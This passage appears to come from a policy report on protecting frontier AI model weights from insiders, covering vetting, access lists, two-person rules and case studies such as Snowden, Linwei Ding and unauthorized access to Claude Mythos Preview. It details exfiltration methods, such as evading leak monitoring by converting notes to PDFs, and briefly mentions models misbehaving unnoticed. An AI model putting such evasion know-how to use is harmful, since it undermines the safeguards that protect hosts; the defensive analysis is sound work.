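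The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees. But it thought the test had some use in deterring people and getting them to confess, because many people believe it works. Security managers may believe it too, and relax their other precautions. The Department of Energy, which owns the nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its screening programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The adjudicative guidelines also forbid officials to act against someone solely because an examiner thought the charts looked deceptive.

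The council's review is more than 20 years old, and a better lie detector may be developed. It would have to be extremely accurate to avoid flagging mostly innocent people. If it caught 4 betrayers in the invented company, it could wrongly flag only 4 of the 4,995 other employees for half of those flagged to be real betrayers. That is an error rate of less than 0.1%.

### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

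In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI eventually blamed Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist with a security clearance who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins had helped the FBI analyse the spores. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial.

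Some scientists still doubt that Ivins was responsible. The FBI traced the spores to a flask that he managed, but more than 100 people had access to it or to samples from it. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the spores coming from the flask but could not prove it alone. Three years later, the Government Accountability Office criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Several of Ivins's colleagues thought he could not have made so much dried anthrax in the laboratory without anyone noticing.

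The Army's vetting of him looks bad even if he was innocent. A panel of behavioural experts, which read his psychiatric records with a court's permission, reported that he had a long history of serious disturbance before the Army hired him. He had burgled sorority houses and harassed a member of the sorority. The panel thought this history should have disqualified him, and that the Army could have discovered it by following up on information it already had. The panel also thought the records supported the FBI's case, so hindsight may have influenced its reading, but the burglaries would be a serious concern even without hindsight.

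The Army's task was hard because an investigator has to find the very few patients who are a threat without frightening the rest away from treatment. Today's guidelines sensibly forbid adjudicators to hold counselling alone against someone, since people with dangerous jobs would otherwise avoid getting help.

The same investigation shows the harm a false accusation can do. Before turning to Ivins, the FBI spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, who had also worked at Fort Detrick. The attorney general publicly called Hatfill a "person of interest", and Hatfill couldn't find work. In 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million and cleared him. A company that flagged 250 loyal employees would probably treat them more gently, but some would surely leave for a competitor, and a few might develop the kind of grudge that the screening was meant to detect.

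The Ivins case is a reason for both biological laboratories and AI companies not to depend on vetting alone. If the FBI was right, a cleared expert carried out the anthrax attacks using the materials and skills his job gave him. If it was wrong, the attacker may have been someone else with access to the flask, whom vetting missed.

### When hackers stole the vetting files

Vetting creates records of people's weaknesses, and those records can be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most federal background checks, announced that hackers had stolen the background records of 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million had applied for checks, and most of the others were their spouses or partners. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, and American officials blamed China for the theft.

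Completed Standard Form 86s can help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to recruit by showing who has money trouble and whose relatives live within its reach. Some of the stolen data will be useful for decades, even after people pay off their debts, because they can't change their fingerprints or, in most cases, their families.

The government is now combining its vetting records into what the Performance Accountability Council calls a single "Low Side Repository", meaning one held on a network at a lower level of classification. This should save agencies a good deal of duplicated work, and one repository is easier to defend than many scattered copies, but a single breach would expose more records.

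An AI company that began vetting its staff this thoroughly would face the same problem on a smaller scale. A spy who stole its files would learn which employees handle the weights and how to put pressure on them, and the leading companies' security is still only around SL3. Leaving the most sensitive part of the vetting to a government agency would keep those files off the company's computers, though the agency's own security record is flawed.

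### What companies and universities can ask

Companies could not copy the clearance process. Since 1988, federal law has barred most private employers, but not government agencies, from using lie detectors. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) recounts Senate testimony that wrongly failed tests had been harming an estimated 400,000 workers a year. The National Research Council's findings suggest that companies lose little by not using the tests. Other restrictions matter more, particularly in California, where most of the leading AI companies are based.

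| Subject | Security clearance | Private employer in California |
|---|---|---|
| Lie detector | Some agencies require a test | Federal law forbids it in most cases |
| Past cannabis use | Candidates must disclose it | State law stops most employers from asking |
| Mental health | Adjudicators consider psychological conditions | Disability law bars medical questions before a job offer |
| Foreign ties | Investigators look into relatives, friends, property and business interests | Employers can ask, within discrimination law |
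| After hiring | Computers keep checking outside records | Employers mostly see conduct at work |

California also makes it hard for employers to hire outside investigators to vet candidates. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an analysis on the national security law site Just Security, explains that an employer who commissions an investigative report on a candidate must disclose what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because candidates shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. The rules exist for good reason, since a false report can ruin a career and the candidate is often the only one who can correct it. Congress could make a narrow exception for a few sensitive AI jobs.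 The government could also do the checks itself and send the company only a recommendation, which may become possible under NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum that offers AI companies help with vetting.

Universities generally screen people less than companies do. Admissions committees judge whether applicants will make good scientists, and visa officials do most of whatever security screening foreign students receive. Universities do check visitors and partners against government lists of restricted people and organisations, and they write access rules for projects that involve export-controlled technology. Britain requires many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to get government approval before they start, so that universities don't have to investigate them. A full American clearance would be impractical for many visiting researchers, who would leave before the 243 days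 it takes were up.

### The dependence on foreign researchers

The biggest difference between the hosts is probably whom they can hire. DCSA says non-citizens can't hold a clearance, although in rare cases they may receive a limited authorisation. According to figures in the Just Security analysis, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them are now citizens, so a citizens-only rule would exclude fewer than 70%, but still a great many. Researchers with first degrees from Chinese universities made up 38% of the authors at leading AI conferences in 2024, up from 29% five years earlier. Universities depend on foreign talent at least as much, since for years most full-time graduate students in computer science at American universities have come from abroad.

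Agencies also lose some citizens to the clearance process. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, warned that the rules on drug use may disqualify or discourage experts, especially from Silicon Valley. It said that a Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence takes six months to more than a year. An agency with its own frontier model would therefore have more thoroughly vetted staff but would hire them from a much smaller pool. If the people it couldn't hire included those best able to notice the model misbehaving, vetting would make betrayal by staff less likely but increase the chance that the model's misbehavior went unnoticed.

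In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed something like an agency's hiring rule on Anthropic. On June 12, three days after the company released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department sent it an export-control letter. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the letter as ordering the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, "by any foreign national", including the company's own employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. The department withdrew the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation.

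The government's stated reasons were national security and a disputed flaw that let users get around the model's safeguards. A ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for such a flaw, since an American could exploit it too. The letter also made no distinction between a foreign engineer who had worked at Anthropic for years and an anonymous customer overseas. RUSI pointed out that the ban had shown allied countries they could lose access to an American model overnight, which strengthened the case in Europe for building their own.

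### Should nationality decide who gets access?

Supporters of nationality limits worry more about coercion than disloyalty. A government can threaten a researcher's parents if they live in its territory, and interviewing the researcher won't reveal whether it intends to. Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work. American investigators also can't easily check what someone did in China or Russia. According to prosecutors, the engineer who took chip documents from Google was a Chinese citizen with undisclosed roles at two technology companies in China. A nationality rule also takes little effort to apply, while proper vetting takes months.

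Opponents often point out that most American spies were born in the United States, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, reported a figure of 65% from a 2008 study by the Pentagon's research centre. About one in eight US residents was foreign-born at the time, so if the other 35% of spies were born abroad, foreign-born people were heavily over-represented. The study also covered only Americans, so it is a poor guide to the risk from foreign citizens.

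The Cato Institute (2021), a libertarian think tank that favours open immigration, calculated that the chance of a foreign-born person in the United States committing an espionage-related crime and being found out was about 1 in 2.2 million per year. This average includes millions of people with no access to valuable secrets, so the risk among researchers with access to a frontier model must be higher. The calculation also leaves out spies who were never caught. Cato concluded that the danger doesn't justify broad and costly restrictions on foreigners in general. That could be right, but an AI company can't use it to decide whom to trust with its weights.

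The rarity of betrayal is a better argument against a general ban. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 native-born researchers would betray a company and 4 in 1,000 foreign-born ones would. A company that excluded 1,000 foreign-born researchers would lose 996 loyal people to keep out 4 disloyal ones, and would still face betrayal by native-born staff. Some of the 996 would go to work for a competitor in another country, possibly China, which recruits actively. That ratio might still be acceptable for a post with access to the weights, because one theft could do the company more harm than hiring from a smaller group.

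Just Security proposes deciding by a person's contacts and conduct instead. American rules on weapons technology already let certain organisations give foreign employees access to it after checking for regular travel to particular countries, business ties there or continuing contact with their governments' agents. Under the proposal, most staff at an AI company would be checked only for immigration status and against official watch lists. People who use unreleased models, or test them for help with biological weapons or hacking, would get a closer review. The few who can move the weights or turn off a model's safeguards would go through something like a clearance, followed by continuous vetting.

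This seems a better plan than a ban, mostly because it concentrates effort where a betrayal would do the most damage. A review of contacts is also meant to find undisclosed business roles in China, although a dishonest employee will try to hide them. Screening does less against coercion, because a government can threaten a researcher's imprisoned brother even if the researcher has a spotless record and no dealings with any government.

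Chinese citizens would remain the hardest case under any of these plans. The weapons rules set a policy of refusing them licences, and the exceptions in the ordinary export rules for citizens of friendly countries don't apply to them. Just Security suggests keeping them out of tests that try to draw weapons information from a model while letting them do other work. That may satisfy the present rules, but the June 30 withdrawal covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a company that hires a foreign researcher today can't be sure the government will let that person use its next model.

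## Limiting what one trusted person can take

Vetting will always miss somebody. In the invented company with 5,000 staff, even a very good screen missed one of the five people who would betray the company. A host therefore also needs controls that apply to people it already trusts. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a paper on AI inside government agencies, quotes a definition of insider risk that covers people who use their "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm". Unwitting insiders matter because thieves often get help from colleagues who think they are doing a favour.

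### Six controls and their gaps

Each of the usual controls has a gap, so a host needs several at once.

| Control | How a host applies it to a model | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Short access list | Only a few named people can open the weights | Anyone on the list, or an administrator who can change it |
| Need-to-know | Engineers see documents for their own project only | Staff who maintain the whole system |
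| Two-person rule | A second person must approve before anyone copies the weights or turns off a safeguard | Two people who collude, or an approver who doesn't look |
| Logging | Computers record who opened, copied or printed what | Shared passwords, and logs that nobody reads |
| Limits on copying | The host blocks portable drives and caps how fast data can leave | A phone camera, a microphone or a good memory |
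| Reporting by colleagues | Staff tell the security team about odd behaviour | Loyalty, embarrassment and fear of an overreaction |

The two-person rule is best known from nuclear weapons. In the control centre for American land-based missiles, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Anthropic introduced a version of the rule for access to its model weights in May 2025, when it tightened security for Claude Opus 4.

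Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. Such a cap works because the weights are so large. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take about 230 days, and somebody should notice in that time. But 500 documents describing a company's methods, at 2 megabytes each, would get out in under three hours, so the cap does almost nothing to protect those methods.

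Anthropic did not require these measures to withstand "sophisticated insiders", which it defined to include anyone with lasting access to systems that process the weights. Its later risk report made the same exclusion. A two-person rule matters most for these insiders.

### The arithmetic of a short access list

Cutting the number of people with access is probably the cheapest of these controls, and the calculation for Meta's LLaMA recipients, with years added, gives an idea of how much it helps. Let p be the chance that one person betrays the host in a given year. If n people have access for t years, the chance that all of them stay loyal throughout is (1 − p)^(nt), so the chance of at least one betrayal is:

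1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying the organization in any given year. Over three years, the chance of at least one betrayal is about 1.5% with 50 people and about 26% with 1,000.

Under a two-person rule, theft by insiders requires at least two people to turn. Among 1,000 people, there is a 74.1% chance that nobody turns in three years and a 22.2% chance that exactly one person does, which leaves a 3.7% chance that two or more do. Among 50 people, the chance of two or more is about 0.01%. If people act independently, these figures slightly overstate the risk, because two strangers who both turned would still have to find each other.

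The value of p is made up, and nobody knows the real one. Herbig counted 67 known offenders in about 25 years. Among roughly 4 million clearance holders, that is about 1 in 1.5 million per year. But that rate excludes spies who were never caught, and most clearance holders never handle anything as valuable as a frontier model. The formula is more useful for comparing a long access list with a short one than for predicting a theft.

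Spies can also use a short list to choose whom to approach. If foreign services concentrated on the 50 people and made each of them ten times as likely to turn, the chance of at least one betrayal would rise from 1.5% to about 14%. That is still better than 26%, but much of the list's benefit would be lost. This is a good reason to keep the list secret.

### Why betrayals are not independent

The formula assumes that each person decides independently whether to betray the host. But an insider who needs a second person can try to recruit one, and will probably start with a friend. Suppose one in ten lone betrayers succeeds in recruiting someone.

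| People with access | One person is enough | Two needed, all independent | Two needed, and one lone betrayer in ten recruits a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.16% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 3.7% | 5.9% |

For the list of 50, recruitment makes the two-person rule about 15 times weaker. The rule still cuts the risk by a factor of about nine, so it is well worth having.

Organisations tend to dismiss the possibility that insiders will work together. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the nuclear security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, cites a survey of nuclear security experts in which nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. But about 10% of the crimes in one database it cites involved insiders conspiring. In 1998, a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons facilities tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium,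 which may have been enough for a bomb.

In February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted three Silicon Valley engineers on charges of conspiring to steal trade secrets from Google and other companies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Prosecutors allege that some of the material went to Iran. SpaceDaily's *US charges engineers with sending Google trade secrets to Iran* (2026) reports that the three are two sisters and the husband of one of them, so they are far less independent of one another than three unrelated people would be.

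Outsiders can also force two loyal people to cooperate. In December 2004, in another of Bunn and Sagan's cases, a gang stole about £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast. Opening the vault required two bank officials, so the gang held both officials' families hostage.

Shared grievances can also turn several people against their institution at once. Layoffs or a bitter dispute over safety could make everyone on a team more likely to turn in the same month, and the people who must approve each other's requests are usually on the same team.

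A host can reduce this problem by choosing the second person at random from another department. If a thief has recruited one of 20 possible approvers, each request has only a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the accomplice and otherwise goes to a loyal colleague. However, an approver from another department may not understand the request, and an engineer who has to review dozens of requests a day will soon approve them all.

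### Snowden and the people who run the computers

Edward Snowden copied a huge number of secret documents from the NSA, and newspapers began publishing them in June 2013. He had worked at the agency's Hawaii site for two contractors, first as a system administrator for Dell and then for less than three months with Booz Allen Hamilton.

Need-to-know rules work badly for administrators, who have to back up everyone's files and repair everyone's accounts. An analyst who follows one country's navy, by contrast, needs only the files on that navy. Officials told NPR in 2013 that Edward Snowden's duties included moving sensitive documents to a safer part of the network, so his copying looked like part of his job. Reuters reported that the NSA had not yet installed its latest anti-leak software at the Hawaii site where he worked, because the site's network didn't have the capacity to run it.

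The NSA told Congress in 2014 that one of Snowden's colleagues had typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request, without realising that Snowden could capture it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords or tricking his co-workers. If the NSA's account is right, the log would have recorded some of Snowden's activity under the colleague's name.

The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that Snowden had taken more than 1.5 million documents and had begun downloading in bulk in the summer of 2012. Snowden's defenders dispute the number, and the journalists he gave documents to received far fewer. Many people think he was right to expose the NSA's surveillance, and in 2020 a federal appeals court found that the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records had been illegal. Whatever one thinks of his motives, containment failed, because the NSA did not stop a contractor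 from copying files for months.

The NSA's response was sensible. Its director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for administrators and said the agency would replace about 90% of them with automated systems. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the NSA had not consistently applied two-person control to its data centres and equipment rooms. The agency also could not show that it had reduced the number of people with special computer privileges, because it didn't know how many there had been at the start.

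That same month the FBI arrested Harold Martin, another Booz Allen contractor who had worked at the NSA. Martin had been taking secret material home for about 20 years and had some 50 terabytes of data. Prosecutors never showed that he had passed any of it on. But he kept taking it for three years after Snowden's leaks, when the agency was supposedly watching for this kind of theft.

Logging worked better in a smaller case in 2017, when a news website asked the government about a secret NSA report that somebody had sent it. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the website from her work computer. The FBI arrested her within days. A good log can identify a leaker quickly once the host knows what to look for, but by then the document is out, so this would be little help if someone had leaked model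 weights.

### The colleagues who noticed Teixeira

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computers for an intelligence unit. From 2022 he posted secret intelligence, much of it about the war in Ukraine, to friends on Discord, a chat service. Some of the documents spread across the internet, and the FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

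The Air Force inspector general's report, published in December 2023, is mostly about the people around Teixeira. Colleagues had seen him reading intelligence unrelated to his job, and one saw him writing some of it down. Supervisors told him to stop and later caught him doing it again. A few members of the unit knew about most of this behavior and deliberately did not report all of it, because they feared that security officials would "overreact". The inspector general concluded that a full report from any of them would probably have shortened the leak by several months.

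The unit had also weakened its other controls. Its leaders gave computer staff intelligence briefings to show them why their work mattered, but this made it harder for anyone to question why Teixeira was reading intelligence. On night shifts people could be alone for hours, and nobody controlled what they printed. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people.

Bunn and Sagan had described this pattern nine years earlier. In their cases, managers assume that betrayal could not happen in their organisation, trust background checks to have dealt with the risk, and explain away warning signs. Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, had alarmed colleagues with his views, but his superiors wrote him favourable evaluations and moved him to another post. Staff also ignore security rules that get in the way of work, often with their managers' approval. The shared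 passwords in the CIA's hacking unit fit the same pattern.

Bunn and Sagan chose cases that ended in failure, so their guide can't be used to estimate how often a warning sign leads to nothing. Nearly every large office has someone who complains bitterly about management or stays late for no obvious reason, and very few of these people are spies. Colleagues know this, which is partly why they don't report what they see. The fear of an overreaction in Teixeira's unit suggests keeping the first response to a report small. People will be more willing to report a friend if they expect it to lead to a conversation and a temporary limit on access than if they expect it to end the friend's career.

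Agencies have some advantage because their staff have a formal duty to report concerns about colleagues and can lose their clearance if they don't, while companies mostly rely on goodwill. But Teixeira's colleagues had that duty, and it didn't prevent his leaks.

### Linwei Ding's copies from Google

The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who worked on the software for the company's AI supercomputers. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). They later added charges of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

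He copied text from Google's files into the notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The conversion helped him get past the software Google used to monitor data leaving its network. He started in May 2022 and continued for about a year. During that time he was secretly working with two companies based in China, one of which he had founded.

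Google caught Ding only in December 2023, when it noticed him uploading more files. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement saying he had deleted the copies. He didn't mention the earlier uploads, which Google found after he resigned. Prosecutors said that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China, so that he seemed to be at work. The colleague may have thought this was harmless, as may the colleague of Snowden's who reportedly typed in a password for him.

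At the trial, Ding's lawyer argued that Google had not treated the documents as secrets because thousands of employees could open them. The jury didn't accept this, but an access list that long should worry any company that has one. If each person on a list of 3,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of betraying the company in a given year, the formula gives about a 59% chance of at least one betrayal in three years.

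Staff can also take secrets to a domestic competitor. Elon Musk's xAI alleged in a lawsuit that Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, stole secrets to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI said that Li resigned three days after selling about $7 million of its shares, and that he had admitted the theft in writing. If both accounts are right, the last weeks before a resignation are risky, since Ding also copied files less than two weeks before he left. A company could reasonably cut off a departing engineer's access on the day they give notice and check the logs of their earlier activity.

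### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes the case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he planted the recorder around September 28. He had no authority to enter the room, where executives often discussed unpublished research and product plans.

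The room had no camera at the time. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that cameras elsewhere had filmed Alfozan near it about six times that month. OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says filmed him coming in and checking behind the television. The complaint also says he had repeatedly used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. OpenAI said its own AI models had helped it identify the device and trace it to him. The company fired him and called the FBI, which arrested him on October 9.

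Prosecutors have since made broader claims. They say investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings, along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). They also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). They say he discussed Saudi AI projects with a member of the royal family, and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026).

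The case has not gone to trial, and Alfozan is charged with intercepting conversations, not theft or espionage. His lawyer told the court in November that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that a judge released him on a $1 million bond, that the government then asked the court to revoke his release, and that a hearing was set for December 3.

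OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. But a recorder in an executive meeting would have captured methods and plans, and limits on copying files don't prevent that. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers say AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. The most useful control in this case would have been locking the room where the executives met.

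How well OpenAI detected the recording depends on which allegations are true. If Alfozan planted only one recorder, the company did very well to find it in two days, but if he had already recorded dozens of meetings, it missed nearly all of them.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to the public. It offered the model to a group of large companies, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and about 40 other organisations, so they could find flaws in their own systems. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed two weeks later that a handful of people in a private online forum had also gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

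The group reportedly needed working credentials and the model's online address. A member of the forum who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models had the credentials. The group guessed the address using information from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

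This looks like a failure to apply need-to-know. The contractor's employee had a good reason to use some of Anthropic's models, but the employee's credentials apparently also gave access to one that the employee had no assignment to test. Even when a model's address is hard to guess, the system still needs to check whether each user may use that model. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could reach other unreleased models too.

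Logging also seems to have failed. The group used Mythos Preview regularly and avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape notice. Anthropic was probably watching for dangerous requests, but it could also have looked for unauthorized users.

David Lindner, head of security at the software firm Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He said that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). The formula supports his general point. With 5,000 people and p at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one betrayal within a year is about 39%. Lindner also said that if a random forum could get in, China already had, but this is a guess for which he offered no evidence.

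The outsiders never had the weights, so Anthropic could in principle shut them out by cancelling the credentials. That makes the incident much less serious than a theft of the weights. But two weeks of access might be enough for someone who wants to break into a bank soon.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Host | How long it lasted | How the host found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Agency | About a year | Newspapers published the documents |
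| Teixeira | Agency | More than a year | Documents spread online |
| Ding | Company | About 19 months from first upload to discovery | Google noticed a later upload |
| OpenAI recorder (alleged) | Company | Two days for the device, perhaps months for other recordings | Staff found the device |
| Mythos Preview | Company | About two weeks | Apparently from a reporter |

Agencies did no better here. They had clearances, a legal duty to report and long prison sentences to deter people, yet they learned of the losses in the Snowden and Teixeira cases from the public. Five cases prove little, especially since both men wanted other people to read what they took. The table would not include spies in either kind of host who kept their thefts quiet.

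None of the five cases involved a frontier model's weights. People took documents, allegedly recorded conversations, or used a model they had no right to use. The limits on copying weights may be working, or thieves may have found other targets easier. A company that puts most of its effort into guarding the weights should at least consider the second explanation.

### Shared computers and short stays in universities

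University research groups are small, and a professor with 20 students and assistants knows all of them, so a short access list ought to be easy to keep. But the group usually does its computing on a cluster that hundreds or thousands of people share, and the cluster's administrators can normally open anyone's files.

One careless user on a shared cluster can cause trouble for many others. In May 2020 attackers broke into academic supercomputers across Europe, mostly with login details stolen from researchers, including some from universities in Canada, China and Poland. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, and many had set up logins that let them move between centres without a password, so the attackers could do the same. Administrators took ARCHER, then Britain's national academic supercomputer, offline and made every user replace their login details. The attackers seem to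 have wanted mainly to mine cryptocurrency, but someone trying to steal a model would have had the same access.

People also leave universities often, and their accounts tend to stay open after they go. Suppose five of the 20 members leave each year and five new ones arrive. If the group closes accounts promptly, 20 people have access at any time, for a total of 200 person-years over a decade. If it never closes any, 65 people have access by the tenth year, and the total is 425 person-years. With p still at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one betrayal rises from about 2% to about 4%. Old accounts are also attractive to hackers, because the owner isn't there to notice a strange login.

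Reporting by colleagues is probably weakest in universities. Doctoral students depend on their supervisors for funding and references, so they will hesitate to report a supervisor for keeping a model on a home computer. Many laboratories also have no security officer to report to. Sharing files with a friend at another university is normal scientific behaviour, so colleagues may not find it odd.

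The few laboratories that have a dangerous model could fix these weaknesses cheaply. They could put a hazardous biological model on a separate machine, give three people access and close each person's account when they leave. At the same invented rate, the chance of a betrayal in three years would be about 0.09%, far lower than a company with a thousand people on its access list could achieve. But it would be hard to persuade a professor to take these steps for a model that the group hopes to publish soon.

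## Secure buildings, networks and computers

Access lists and two-person rules only restrict people who reach the model through the host's own controls. Someone who steals a server, or breaks into it from another country, can bypass them. Governments guard against this by keeping secrets in special buildings and on separate networks. A company can't quickly copy these facilities, which makes them one of the main advantages an agency could have in securing a frontier model.

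### What a classified facility adds to a data centre

A commercial data centre has fences, guards and cameras, but its operators care most about keeping the machines running. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that centres for training frontier models need a different standard, because having such valuable weights and methods in one place will attract foreign states and skilled insiders.

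American agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), which can be a single room or a whole building. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose adapting the SCIF rules for AI. They would keep these features:

| Feature | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, and normally no windows | Breaking in, or watching from outside |
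| Soundproofing | Listening through the walls |
| Two interlocking doors at each entrance | Following an authorised person inside |
| Motion sensors, with a time limit for guards to respond | Getting in unnoticed |
| Metal shielding and filtered power | Reading the faint signals that computers give off |
| A ban on phones and wireless devices | Recording, or sending data out by radio |
| Alarmed pipes around cables | Tapping the line between buildings |

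Classified computers also run on their own networks. An air gap separates these networks from the internet, and staff move data across the gap through filters or on inspected drives. Agencies and their contractors can buy encryption devices that the NSA has certified to a higher standard than those on general sale.

An air gap is weakest where data has to cross it. In 2008 an infected portable drive carried malicious software onto the US military's classified networks, and the Pentagon spent more than a year removing it. Secure rooms also do little to stop theft by the people who work in them, such as the CIA officer who took the Vault 7 files.

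### The protesters who got into Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons, planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace protesters, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside wall and hit it with a hammer.

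The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that the alarms worked but the guards handled them badly. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another checked with a movable camera, which the rules didn't allow for this purpose, and missed the protesters, who were in the picture. The fixed camera covering that area had been broken for about six months. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive said he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered.

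That officer took 20 minutes to arrive, and false alarms had been routine, according to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*. Under the SCIF rules, guards have 5 minutes to respond if secret material is lying in the open and 15 if staff have locked it away.

The management problems behind this had built up over years. One contractor maintained the cameras and alarms while another employed the guards. Y-12 didn't class cameras as critical equipment, so repairs could wait, and guards were supposed to check in person instead. Federal officials saw a daily list of broken equipment but believed they had no power to make the contractor fix it. Quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments had been favourable since at least 2010, and senior officials thought Y-12 was one of their better sites. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that even after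 the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's test for guards in a guard official's patrol vehicle.

The protesters never got into the building, so the incident did not test the last barrier, but armed thieves would have had 20 minutes to try to breach it. A host could have every feature in the table above and still be this vulnerable. Its own reports might not show the weakness, so surprise drills would be a better check.

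### The SharePoint breach of 2025

In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, to break into hundreds of organisations. One was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons and owns Y-12. Microsoft said three Chinese groups began exploiting the flaws as early as July 7 (Salem, 2025, *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*).

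The Energy Department confirmed that the SharePoint attack began affecting it, including the NNSA, on July 18. Cyber Daily reported that the department's press secretary said the attack reached only a small number of systems and credited the department's wide use of Microsoft's cloud service. The flaws existed only in copies of SharePoint that organisations ran on their own servers, according to Quartz.

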